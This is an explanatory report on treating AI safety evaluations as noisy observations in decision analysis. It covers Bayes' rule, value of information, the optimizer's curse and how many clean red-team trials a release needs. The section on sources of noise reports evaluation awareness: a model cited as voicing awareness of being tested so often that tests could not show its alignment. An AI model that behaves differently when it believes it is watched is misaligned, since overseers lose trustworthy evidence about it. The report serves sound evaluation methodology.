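# Modelling imperfect AI evaluations as noisy observations in decision analysis

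## The hidden state, the test result and the decision

Decision analysis is a discipline for choosing between actions when the facts that determine the best choice are uncertain. An AI evaluation is a test that a developer, a public institute or an outside firm runs on an AI system to learn what it can do or how it tends to behave. Decision analysis applies to AI evaluations whenever somebody has to act on a test score. In the plainest case, a developer has trained a new system, run a dangerous-capability test on it, and must now release it or hold it back. The test is a set of tasks meant to show whether the system could give real help with, say, building a weapon or breaking into a computer network.

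According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before deployment and offers the results as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. The results are evidence, but a test that finds nothing does not prove that the system is safe. The score depends on whether the system is safe, but also on the choice of tasks, on luck and on whoever marked the answers, so a dangerous system can pass and a safe one can fail. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, a mathematical study of release gates for machine-learning models, Pollanen (2026) treats acceptability from the outset as a property of the candidate model that tests detect only imperfectly.

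A decision model therefore needs two variables instead of the shortcut's one. The *hidden state* is the fact that the decision depends on but nobody observes directly, in this case whether the system is dangerous if released. The *evaluation result* is what the test reports, either "danger found" or "clean".

The tools for handling such a pair date from the 1960s. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), showed how to choose an experiment and an action together by averaging losses over the experiment's possible results. Ronald Howard of Stanford named decision analysis in the same decade. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) credits him with defining the value of information in 1966. This value is the fall in expected loss from seeing a result before choosing.

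The influence diagram, the picture that goes with this method, grew out of a contract with the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, under which analysts at SRI International wanted a way to describe a decision problem to a computer. Howard and Matheson set out the idea in a 1981 report, which they reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). The report first appeared in a journal in the special issue that Horvitz (2005) introduced in *From the Guest Editor*. Horvitz dates the invention to the late 1970s, but the inventors' *Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates it to the mid-1970s.

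### The diagram in words

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision, with nodes for uncertain facts, choices and payoffs. Arrows join the nodes and never form a loop. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents. In the formal version that van Merwijk and colleagues use, each uncertain node carries a probability distribution for every combination of its parents' values, and solving the diagram means finding the rule that picks the best action for each thing the decision maker might know. The release decision needs four nodes (hidden state, evaluation result, decision, loss) and four arrows:

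- **Hidden state → evaluation result.** The probability of "danger found" is different for a dangerous system and for a safe one. An arrow into an uncertain node means this kind of dependence and nothing stronger.
- **Evaluation result → decision.** The developer knows the result when choosing. Arrows into a decision node always have this meaning: they show what the decision maker knows at that moment.
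- **Hidden state → loss**, and **decision → loss.** The cost depends on what the developer does and on what the system really is.

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. No arrow runs from the decision to the hidden state, because releasing a system exposes people to any danger it already poses but does not create that danger. None runs from the result to the loss, because a test result causes no loss by itself, though Howard and Matheson allow for that arrow when the test damages the thing being tested. None runs from the hidden state to the decision, because the developer cannot observe that state directly.

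The most important feature of the diagram is that no arrow runs from the hidden state to the decision. Howard and Matheson add that arrow to model clairvoyance, which is perfect knowledge of the uncertain fact. They also warn that if a decision tree begins by resolving the hidden fact, it wrongly gives the decision maker that knowledge. Anyone who treats an evaluation score as the hidden fact makes the same mistake, because they assume perfect knowledge when they have only the result of an imperfect test.

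AI safety researchers also use these diagrams to study an AI system's incentives. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), for example, shows how a diagram with an AI system at the decision node can be used to work out which facts the system has an incentive to control or respond to. In the release problem, the decision node belongs to the developer, who is uncertain about the AI system.

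### Why the result is a child of the state

Mathematically, the arrow between state and result can run in either direction, because the joint probability can be written as P(state) × P(result given state) or as P(result) × P(state given result). Howard and Matheson point out that such expansions are logically equivalent, but they differ in how easily a person can supply the numbers. The developer sees the result first and must then judge the state, so the decision calls for the second form. But people usually find it more natural to assess the first, by estimating how likely a system like this is to be dangerous and how often the test would catch it if it were.

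*Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, by Shachter, gives a causal reason for the same preference. An observation is usually an effect of its parent, and people find it more natural to build such models from cause to effect. One of his examples is close to a release decision. A production process may have drifted out of alignment, which would affect product quality, and a manager tests a sample before deciding whether to ship.

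There is a practical reason too. An evaluator can measure how often a test errs by running it on cases whose true answer is known, and can then carry those error rates over to a new population in which danger is rarer or commoner. A medical primer, *Likelihood ratios*, describes such rates as immune to prevalence. A table of P(state given result) has no such immunity; it goes wrong as soon as the mix of systems under test changes. (Error rates travel less well than the primer's phrase suggests, but they travel better than that.)

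### Error rates and Bayes' rule

The *reliability* of a test with two possible results consists of two numbers, its sensitivity and specificity for the system at hand. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the test reports danger when the system is dangerous. *Specificity* is the probability that it reports clean when the system is safe, and one minus specificity is the *false-alarm rate*. Sensitivity and specificity come from diagnostic medicine, and *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) traces them to a 1947 paper by Yerushalmy.

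The third ingredient is the *prior*, the probability of danger before anyone sees the result. Bayes' rule combines the three:

P(danger given result) = P(danger) × P(result given danger) ÷ P(result)

The same rule holds with "safe" in place of "danger". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(result), the awkward term, and leaves a version in odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p):

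posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous divided by its probability if the system is safe. *Bayes at the Bedside*, a paper on biomarkers for multiple sclerosis, gives the ratios for a yes-or-no test. A positive result has the ratio sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), and a negative result has the ratio (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a useless test has a ratio of 1 for both results.

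In this report, "positive" has its medical sense, so a positive result means "danger found" and a negative result is a clean one. Work on grading AI answers often uses "positive" to mean "answer correct", so that a false positive is a wrong answer marked right. Pollanen's paper uses "sensitivity" for the share of *good* models that a release gate keeps, which this report calls specificity. A reader who carries a number from one literature to the other without checking the definitions can swap the two error rates.

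### A running example

Suppose the developer thinks the new system has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous before testing it. The test has sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.9. The loss is 100 units for releasing a dangerous system, 10 for holding back a safe one and forgoing its benefits, and zero for the other two outcomes. These numbers are invented to make the example easy to follow.

It helps to imagine 1,000 systems that look like this one before testing.

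| | "Danger found" | "Clean" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 systems with a positive result, 80 are dangerous, so the posterior probability of danger is 80 ÷ 170, or 0.47. Of the 830 with a clean result, 20 are dangerous, so the probability is 0.024. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answers. The prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, so the posterior odds are 8 to 9. For a clean result, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, about 0.22, and the odds fall to 2 to 81.

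So a system that this fairly accurate test flags as dangerous is still slightly more likely to be safe. The developer should hold it anyway, because at a 0.47 probability of danger, release has an expected loss of 47 and holding has one of 5.3. After a clean result, the expected losses are 2.4 for release and 9.8 for holding, so release is the better choice, although about one in 42 such systems is dangerous. With no test, they are 10 for release and 9 for holding, so the developer would narrowly favour holding. The two actions have the same expected loss when the probability of danger is 1 in 11.

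The result of this calculation depends heavily on the prior, and critics can object that nobody knows it. *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* sets out the same dispute among doctors over medical diagnosis. But a developer who declines to state a prior still relies on one, which others then can't see or dispute. With these error rates and losses, releasing on a clean result makes sense only if the prior was below about 0.31, so a developer who does so has acted on the belief that it was.

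Priors in this field can also lie far from 0.1. Pollanen imagines a training run that yields 500 saved versions of a model, of which 10 meet the standard for release. Each benchmark passes a flawed version 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time. With these figures, which are his illustrations too, a single benchmark would pass, on average, 147 flawed versions and 9.5 good ones, so about 94% of the versions that passed would be unfit for release.

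A clean test result may not justify acting on it, even when it is probably right, as Howard and Matheson's worked example shows. A regulator must permit, restrict or ban a useful chemical that may cause cancer. Before testing, the chemical has a probability of 0.5 of being inactive, 0.4 of being moderately active and 0.1 of being very active, and restriction is the best choice. A laboratory test identifies the true level correctly with probability 0.8, whichever level it is. Restriction is still the best choice after a test result of "inactive", although permitting the chemical would be best if the regulator knew for certain that it was inactive.

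A report of "inactive" is correct with probability 0.90, but there is still about a 1% chance that the chemical is very active, and permitting a very active chemical costs $100 million in expected cancer losses. Averaged over all three activity levels, permitting the chemical after that report costs about $1.6 million, while restricting it costs about $1.2 million.

### Where the noise comes from

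The running example treats 0.8 and 0.9 as known. In practice, both values are hard to obtain for several reasons, each of which changes a different part of the diagram.

The simplest source of noise is the small number of trials. If the dangerous behaviour is rare enough, it may not appear in any of the evaluator's attempts to draw it out. It is therefore better to treat the result as a count of the attempts that produced the behaviour than as a yes or no.

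Another reason is that graders make mistakes. A grader is the person, set of software tests or language model that marks a single output as harmful or harmless, and the developer sees this mark rather than the behaviour itself. Shachter represents a doubtful observation by adding a node, labelled "Report", as a child of the uncertain variable. The decision maker then states how probable each report is for each true value. With this node added, the chain runs from the hidden state to the system's output to the grader's mark, and errors are possible at both steps.

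Even a very precise test may measure the wrong thing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they claim to assess, and describes a gap between performance in pre-deployment evaluations and in the real world. To account for that gap, the decision model needs another node between the danger and the score, representing the capability that the benchmark does measure.

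If the developer knows the test's sensitivity only roughly, the sensitivity becomes a second hidden variable with its own arrow into the result. Sensitivity may also differ between systems, which would make error rates from last year's models an unreliable guide to this year's.

Finally, the system may react to the test. When Howard and Matheson draw the diagram for the buyer of a used car, they omit any arrow from the choice of test to the condition of the car because they believe the seller will not switch cars after hearing which test the buyer has picked. AI evaluators cannot take the equivalent for granted. Evaluation awareness is a system's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. If this belief changes how the system behaves, evaluators may see different behaviour from what users see. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026),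 the outside testing organisation Apollo Research found that Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 voiced awareness of being evaluated so often that the tests could not provide reliable evidence of its actual alignment.

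## When an imperfect test is worth running

All these difficulties concern how well a test works. A prior question is whether the test would be worth running even if the developer knew its error rates exactly. In the running example, a short calculation answers this, and the answer depends as much on the losses as on the test's accuracy.

### The release threshold

Let p be the probability of danger given everything the developer knows when choosing. Release has an expected loss of 100 × p, and holding has one of 10 × (1 − p). Release is therefore the better choice when

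100 × p < 10 × (1 − p), which means p < 10 ÷ 110, the earlier 1 in 11, or about 0.091.

For other losses, the threshold is the holding loss divided by the sum of the two losses. The rule is simpler in odds: releasing is better when the odds of danger are below the holding loss divided by the release loss, here 1 to 10. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so the developer doesn't need to put a dollar value on a catastrophe, but it does have to make the difficult judgment of how many safe systems it would hold back to stop one dangerous release.

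### What information is worth

Without a test, the developer holds the system, at an expected loss of 9. If the developer knew the hidden state before choosing, it would release every safe system, hold every dangerous one and lose nothing. Perfect information is therefore worth 9, and no real test can be worth more. If the staff time, computing and delay for an evaluation add up to more than 9 units, the developer can reject it without estimating its accuracy.

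If the developer runs the imperfect test on the same 1,000 systems, which look alike before testing, 170 test positive and 830 test clean. It holds the 170, of which 90 are safe, and loses 90 × 10 = 900. It releases the 830, of which 20 are dangerous, and loses 20 × 100 = 2,000. The total loss is 2,900, or 2.9 per system, compared with 9 without a test. The test is therefore worth 6.1 per system, about two-thirds of the value of perfect information.

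*The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same subtraction for an ideal decision maker, who knows the error rates, applies Bayes' rule and always picks the best action. The 6.1 is therefore an upper limit, and a developer who overreacts to alarms or ignores them will get less.

The same subtraction gives the value of a second test once the first result is known. Suppose the second test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first. After a positive first result, it is worthless, because even a clean second result leaves the probability of danger at 0.16 and the developer still holds the system. After a clean first result, a positive second result changes the decision from release to hold. Over the 1,000 systems, this stops 16 dangerous releases but also holds 81 safe systems, for a net saving of 790. The second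 test is therefore worth 0.79 per system, far less than the first, and the developer should run it only after a clean result. It is worth even less if the two tests tend to make the same mistakes.

A free test can never have negative value on this definition, because the developer can always ignore the result, but it can still lead to worse releases. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) studies people who receive advice from an AI system and then decide how much checking to do themselves. It shows that advice can make the final decision worse by making further checking no longer worth the effort.

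The running example shows how this could happen with evaluations. Suppose a perfect audit is available for 3 units. With no other test, the developer buys it, because it is worth 9, and no dangerous system is released. If the imperfect test is also available, and free, the expected loss from release after a clean result is only 2.4, so the developer skips the audit, which costs more than that. Counting audit fees, the developer's expected loss falls from 3 to about 2.5, but out of every 1,000 systems, 20 dangerous ones now reach the public. People outside the company are worse off, because they bear the harm and do not pay for audits.

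### Results that cannot change the choice

All of the 6.1 comes from clean results, because the developer would have held every system without a test, and a positive result doesn't change that decision. If a clean result didn't change it either, the test would be worth nothing, however accurate it was.

The test cannot change the decision when the prior is far enough from the release threshold. If the prior probability of danger is 0.5, a clean result lowers it to 0.18, which is still too high for release. If the prior is 0.01, a positive result raises it to 0.075, which is still low enough for release. With these error rates and losses, the test has value only for priors between about 0.012 and the upper limit of 0.31 given earlier. Its value peaks at 6.4 when the prior equals the threshold, where the developer would otherwise be indifferent between releasing and withholding.

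A test can also be worthless for institutional reasons. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, model a firm that evaluates an AI agent it has already deployed and can pay engineers to repair it. They prove that if the firm cannot adjust repairs to the findings, because it has no engineering capacity or fixed the schedule in advance, the evaluation has zero gross value and the firm loses what it paid for it. In the influence diagram, this is a release decision with no arrow from the evaluation result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that the practical value of dangerous-capability evaluations depends on whether the findings affect deployment, and notes that other priorities may override an accurate result.

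Before running a test, a developer can check whether it is worth running by writing down what they will do after each possible result. If the planned action is always the same, the test has no value for this decision, though it may still have some for another. Having more options can give value to a test that had none. Zhang and Esposito describe a firm that has two faults but can fix only one, where an evaluation is worth running to find out which fault is worse.

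Their model also covers how often to repeat a test on a system that keeps changing. Under simplifying assumptions, the best interval between evaluations is proportional to the square root of an evaluation's cost and inversely proportional to the square root of the rate at which the system drifts. If evaluations become four times as expensive, the firm should run them half as often. In their data on an agent that conducts job interviews, uncertainty about the agent's reliability grew within about five weeks to the size of the largest change they saw from any software update. They call that estimate imprecise, but it suggests a result can become outdated quickly.

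### Break-even sensitivity

A clean result justifies release only if the safe systems it frees are worth more than the dangerous ones it lets through. With s for sensitivity, the two sides balance when

(1 − s) × prior × release loss = specificity × (1 − prior) × holding loss.

The left side is the expected loss from dangerous systems that the test misses. The right side is the expected saving from no longer holding safe systems that test clean. The value of s that solves the equation is the *break-even sensitivity*, below which a clean result should not change the decision to hold. In the running example, (1 − s) × 10 = 8.1, so s is 0.19, and a test that misses four in five dangerous systems would still have some value.

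If the loss from releasing a dangerous system is raised to 1,000 and everything else stays the same, the equation becomes (1 − s) × 100 = 8.1, and the break-even sensitivity rises to 0.919. The test with sensitivity 0.8, which was worth 6.1 at the lower loss, is then worth nothing.

| Sensitivity | Value of the test, release loss 100 | Value of the test, release loss 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
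| 0.50 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 6.1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.00 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

As the loss from releasing a dangerous model grows, the probability of danger at which release is acceptable falls, and the test is useful only if a clean result lowers the probability that far. At a release loss of 100, the odds of danger start at 1 to 9 and must fall below 1 to 10, so even weak evidence of safety is enough. At 1,000, they must fall below 1 to 100, which requires a clean result that cuts the odds about elevenfold. This test cuts them by a factor of 4.5, so with these figures it stops being useful once the release loss passes 405.

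Perfect information is still worth 9 at the higher loss, because the loss from holding is still 9 and knowing the truth would still remove it. But this test can no longer supply the information the developer needs. A test that was good enough for a system with modest stakes may therefore not be good enough for one with higher stakes. For harms that appear rarely, reaching a sensitivity of 0.919 may also take a very large number of trials. A developer who does not know whether a test is above the break-even point can calculate what it would be worth to find out.

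When the prior is low enough that the developer would release without a test, a test can help only if an alarm is credible enough to stop the release. With a prior of 0.02, a release loss of 100 and the present false-alarm rate of 0.1, this requires a sensitivity of at least 0.49. The developer should ignore alarms from a less sensitive test.

### Which of two tests is better

The value of a test depends on the prior and the losses, but some tests are at least as useful as others to every decision maker. The statistician David Blackwell proved that this is true of test A compared with test B, whatever the prior and losses, exactly when someone could produce B's results from A's alone, by relabelling them or adding randomness.

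If B's results can be generated from A's, then A cannot be worse, because anyone who has A's results can generate B's and do whatever they would have done with B. The converse is harder to prove. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved it for two possible hidden states, which is enough for a system that is either dangerous or safe, but the general case was still open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with proving the general case for tests with finitely many results, and extends the proof to all tests.

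Many pairs of tests have no such ranking. For two tests with yes-or-no results, A beats B for everybody only if A's positive result has a likelihood ratio at least as high as B's and its clean result has one at least as low. The running example's test and a second test that flags more often, with sensitivity 0.98 and specificity 0.5, can't be ranked this way. At a release loss of 100, the original test is worth 6.1 and the second 4.3. At a loss of 1,000, the original is worth nothing and the second 2.5. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the result will be used for before choosing between them.

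The theorem does apply when an evaluator reduces a score to pass or fail. Anyone with the score can work out the pass or fail, so the reduction can lose information but never add any. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has an example that can be read as a danger test with high, middle and low results. A dangerous system produces these with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a safe one with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the evaluator splits the middle results at random between "danger found" and "clean", the outcome is a two-result test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.75, from which nobody can recover the three original results.

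With the running example's prior and holding loss, and a release loss of 300, the three-result test is worth 2.4, but its pass-or-fail version is worth nothing. The pass-or-fail version would have kept the full 2.4 if the evaluator had counted every middle result as danger. A decision maker choosing between two actions needs only one cut-off, so reducing the results to pass or fail loses no value for that decision maker if the cut-off is in the right place.

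But the right cut-off depends on the losses. For somebody whose release loss is 30, only a high result should stop the release. The three-result test is worth 0.9 to that person, while the version that counts middle results as danger is worth nothing. Developers, regulators and customers have different losses, so an evaluator who publishes only "passed" has chosen a cut-off for all of them.

### Reading a score on a continuous scale

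Many evaluations produce a number rather than a grade, and the hidden state is then a number too. Suppose the true ability of systems of this kind at some dangerous task is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the test adds normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation. If a system scores 70, the best estimate of its ability is 60.

The reason is that a score of 70 can come from a very able system or from a lucky run, and there are many more systems near 50 than near 70. For normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives

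posterior mean = prior mean + w × (score − prior mean),

where w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the noise variance. Here w is 100 ÷ 200, or one half, so the estimate moves half the way from 50 to 70. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. A more precise test, with noise of standard deviation 5, has a w of 0.8 and gives an estimate of 66. A test with noise of 20 gives 54. Some uncertainty remains around the estimate, and in the original case its standard deviation is about 7.

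The same release rule applies. Suppose a system is dangerous if its true ability exceeds 62.8, which again makes the prior probability of danger 0.1. The developer should release when the posterior probability of danger is below 0.091, which corresponds to a score below about 57. The developer should therefore hold a system that scores 60, even though that score is below the danger threshold of 62.8. At a release loss of 1,000, the cut-off drops to about 43, so the developer should hold even a system with an average score.

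### The optimizer's curse

Shrinkage matters most when somebody picks a system because of its score. Suppose ten systems all have a true ability of 50, and a company tests each one, with noise of standard deviation 10, and buys the one that scores highest. The top score will average about 65. The choice itself is fine, since the ten are equally good, but if the company takes the score at face value, it will overestimate the system's ability by about 15 points on average.

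*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest will be too high on average, because it is more likely to have erred upward. In the paper's simplest example, three options are equally good and the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. The effect weakens when the options' true values differ, though less quickly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the results after a reader found an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. At two standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.21.

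Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse lies in the optimistic estimate and need not involve a bad choice. The same bias can affect the estimated value of a test. In a decision tree, the analyst picks the better-looking action on each branch and then averages over the branches. If the payoffs are rough estimates, the average comes out too favourable, so a developer who guesses the losses will tend to make the whole plan seem better than it is. The 6.1 in the running example is free of this bias only because its inputs are assumed to be exact.

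In safety tests, selection often favours low scores instead. A developer with many versions of a model may pick the one that scores lowest for dangerous ability. If ten versions all have a true score of 50, the lowest measured score averages about 35. With 500 such versions, the number in Pollanen's illustration, it would average about 20.

Measured cases of the curse range from trivial to large. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, looked for it in 14 public benchmark rankings. Their snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, had results for 173 systems, and two tied for first with 79.2%. They estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 points of that score, which is more than seven of the 13 rises in the benchmark's top score in 2025. The largest estimated overstatement, 3.9 points, was on a test with only 50 tasks.

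The gap can be much wider when the same few test items are used repeatedly to select a system. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep each rewrite that scored better. With 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

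The standard correction is to shrink every score before comparing them, and to report the shrunken score for the winner. If the ten systems' abilities vary with a standard deviation of 10, the top score averages about 72 and the true ability behind it about 61. Shrinking scores halfway toward 50 removes this gap on average. If all ten systems are equally able, the right w is zero and every estimate should be 50, so the correction depends on how accurately the analyst estimates the variation in ability. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection.

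Shrinkage can change the ranking of systems only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a system that scores 70 on a test with noise of 10 has an estimated ability of 60, while one that scores 68 on a test with noise of 5 has an estimated ability of 64.4, so the second system is the better choice despite its lower score.

Xu and colleagues correct the top score without stating a prior. They repeatedly draw a smaller random set of tasks from the benchmark, rank the systems again, and record how much higher the new winner scores on the smaller set than on the full one. They then rescale the average excess and subtract it from the top score. To check the method, they ranked systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.4 points to 0.7. It accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks,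 so it would not catch a system that had seen the answers during training.

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh tasks. Hu and Tang found that 64 new items were enough to remove the average bias from a reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. They also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including one based on Bayes' rule, but over whole runs none produced better systems than keeping the highest scorer. Their results support correcting the score more strongly than changing the selection rule. A developer who has chosen the safest-looking of many versions should therefore base the release decision on a test with new tasks that played no part in the choice.

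## How much a clean result over many trials proves

The running example assumed a sensitivity of 0.8. Most real evaluations consist of many trials, each a prompt to the system and a graded answer. The sensitivity then depends on the number of trials and how often a dangerous system misbehaves in them.

### The chance of finding nothing

Suppose a dangerous system gives a harmful answer in a fraction p_u of trials, and an acceptable system does so in a smaller fraction p_s, which need not be zero. If the trials are independent, a system with harm rate p gets through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Dividing the dangerous system's probability by the acceptable one's gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

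[(1 − p_u) ÷ (1 − p_s)]^n

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint by Bandana Kaur of the company research group APIsec Research Labs, applies this formula to a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely cited benchmark AdvBench. If a dangerous system misbehaves once in 1,000 trials and an acceptable one half as often, the dangerous system passes all 520 with probability 0.59 and the acceptable one with probability 0.77. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so a clean result reduces the odds that the system is dangerous by less than a quarter.

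A test that flags a system at the first harmful answer would therefore have a sensitivity of 0.41 and a specificity of 0.77. It would still be worth about 1 unit per system in the running example, because the prior is so close to the release threshold, but it would be worth nothing if the release loss were 1,000.

When both rates are small, the ratio is close to e^(−n(p_u − p_s)), so it depends mainly on the number of trials times the difference between the rates. If both rates of harm are ten times lower, reaching about the same ratio takes ten times as many trials.

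### One failure against a clean sheet

If exactly one of the 520 trials produces a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is (p_u ÷ p_s) × [(1 − p_u) ÷ (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1), or 1.54. One failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, because it multiplies the odds of danger by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by 1.30.

At higher harm rates, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed harm. Kaur shows that the two carry equal evidence when p_u is about ln(1/r) ÷ [2n(1 − r)], where r is p_s ÷ p_u. For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this threshold is 1.33 harms per 1,000 trials. Below it, one observed harm is the stronger evidence. Doubling the number of prompts halves the threshold.

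In the preprint's headline comparison, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harm, on a logarithmic scale, when a dangerous system's harm rate, p_u, is 1 in 100. But at that rate a single harm is also evidence of safety, because a dangerous system would produce about five harmful answers in 520 trials and an acceptable one between two and three. Kaur notes that a single harm starts to count as evidence of safety at twice the crossing rate. A clean result therefore outweighs a harm that counts *against* the system only when p_u is between 1.33 and 2.67 per 1,000.

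The analysis so far concerns how often a system does harm. If the question is instead whether it *can* produce a dangerous answer at all, one reproduced example is nearly conclusive. If the procedure wrongly reports such an example 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 20. A clean result from ordinary sampling hardly changes the odds if the dangerous answer is rare enough.

### Why attack success is the wrong measure

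The harm rates in the formula depend on the test as well as the system, since a skilled attacker can get harmful answers where a fixed list of prompts gets none. Kaur therefore restates the formula for a whole testing procedure. Let q₁ be the probability that one run of the procedure finds harmful behaviour in a dangerous system, and q₀ the same probability for an acceptable system. After n independent runs that find nothing, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]^n. For a single run, this is the usual (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity.

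Suppose an expert red-team campaign, a sustained attempt to make the system misbehave, succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds of danger by nine. The fixed benchmark, with its rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, even five failed campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6. If it succeeds against 90% of both kinds, its failure is no evidence. These percentages are illustrative, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀, which can't be determined from a single attack success rate.

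Evaluators can estimate q₁ by running the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. The estimate will be too high if the system under test behaves differently when tested and the control does not. q₀ is harder to estimate because it requires a system known to be acceptable. Evaluators also have to count a campaign as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on earlier answers.

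### How many clean trials a release needs

The release threshold determines how far the odds must fall. If the loss ratio is the release loss divided by the holding loss, a clean result justifies release when its likelihood ratio is no higher than

1 ÷ (loss ratio × prior odds).

With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, Kaur gets a required likelihood ratio of 0.01. The table compares the number of trials needed in this case and in the running example, where the prior odds are 1 to 9. In both cases, an acceptable system misbehaves half as often as a dangerous one.

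| Harm rate of a dangerous system | Running example, release loss 100 | Running example, release loss 1,000 | Loss ratio 100, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 478 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 211 | 4,813 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,108 | 48,156 | 92,097 |

Existing benchmarks can supply 915 prompts, though the largest of the eight that Kaur reviews has only 2,100. If 100,000 trials is the most anyone can run, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

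These minimum sample sizes can rule out acceptable systems. An acceptable system with a harm rate of 0.005 has only about a 1% chance of completing 915 trials with no harm observed, so a developer who requires that result would hold back nearly all such systems.

It is better to allow some harmful answers and run more trials. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, each harmful answer cancels about 139 clean ones. A system tested 5,000 times could give 29 harmful answers and still meet the 0.01 standard, and about four in five acceptable systems would pass. Requiring no harmful answers makes sense when an acceptable system should never give one, and the minimum number of trials then falls from 915 to 459.

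### Error bars

*evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluation results, says that the literature has largely reported scores without error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard method for calculating them. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, a rate s measured over n of them has a standard error of √(s(1 − s) ÷ n), and the 95% interval is s ± 1.96 standard errors. Five harms in 520 trials give an interval from about 0.1% to 1.8%.

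For a clean result, this formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the evaluator had proved the harm rate was exactly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points, and even a few hundred are not enough for rare harms.

An exact method finds the harm rate p at which n clean trials in a row would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ n, an approximation known as the rule of three. For 520 clean trials, the exact limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. This limit is not the probability that the system is dangerous, and calculating that probability still requires a prior.

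Comparing two systems' harm rates takes more data than putting an upper limit on one system's rate. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### Prompts that repeat one another

Benchmark writers often produce a family of prompts from one template, and a system that refuses one prompt in a family will tend to refuse the others. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. If the 520 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and they count as about 95 independent prompts. The likelihood ratio of a clean result then rises from 0.77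 to 0.95, so the result provides almost no evidence.

Kaur calls this substitution a heuristic because the design effect describes the spread of an average, not the chance of seeing no harm. A beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate, gives that chance directly. With a correlation of 0.5 and rare harm, the first clean prompt in a family counts as a full trial, the second as half a trial, the third as a third, and so on. A family of ten is therefore worth 2.93 trials, and the 520 prompts are worth about 152. The likelihood ratio is 0.93, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to about 2%. The usual correction somewhat understates the evidence from a clean result, but most of the apparent evidence disappears under both methods.

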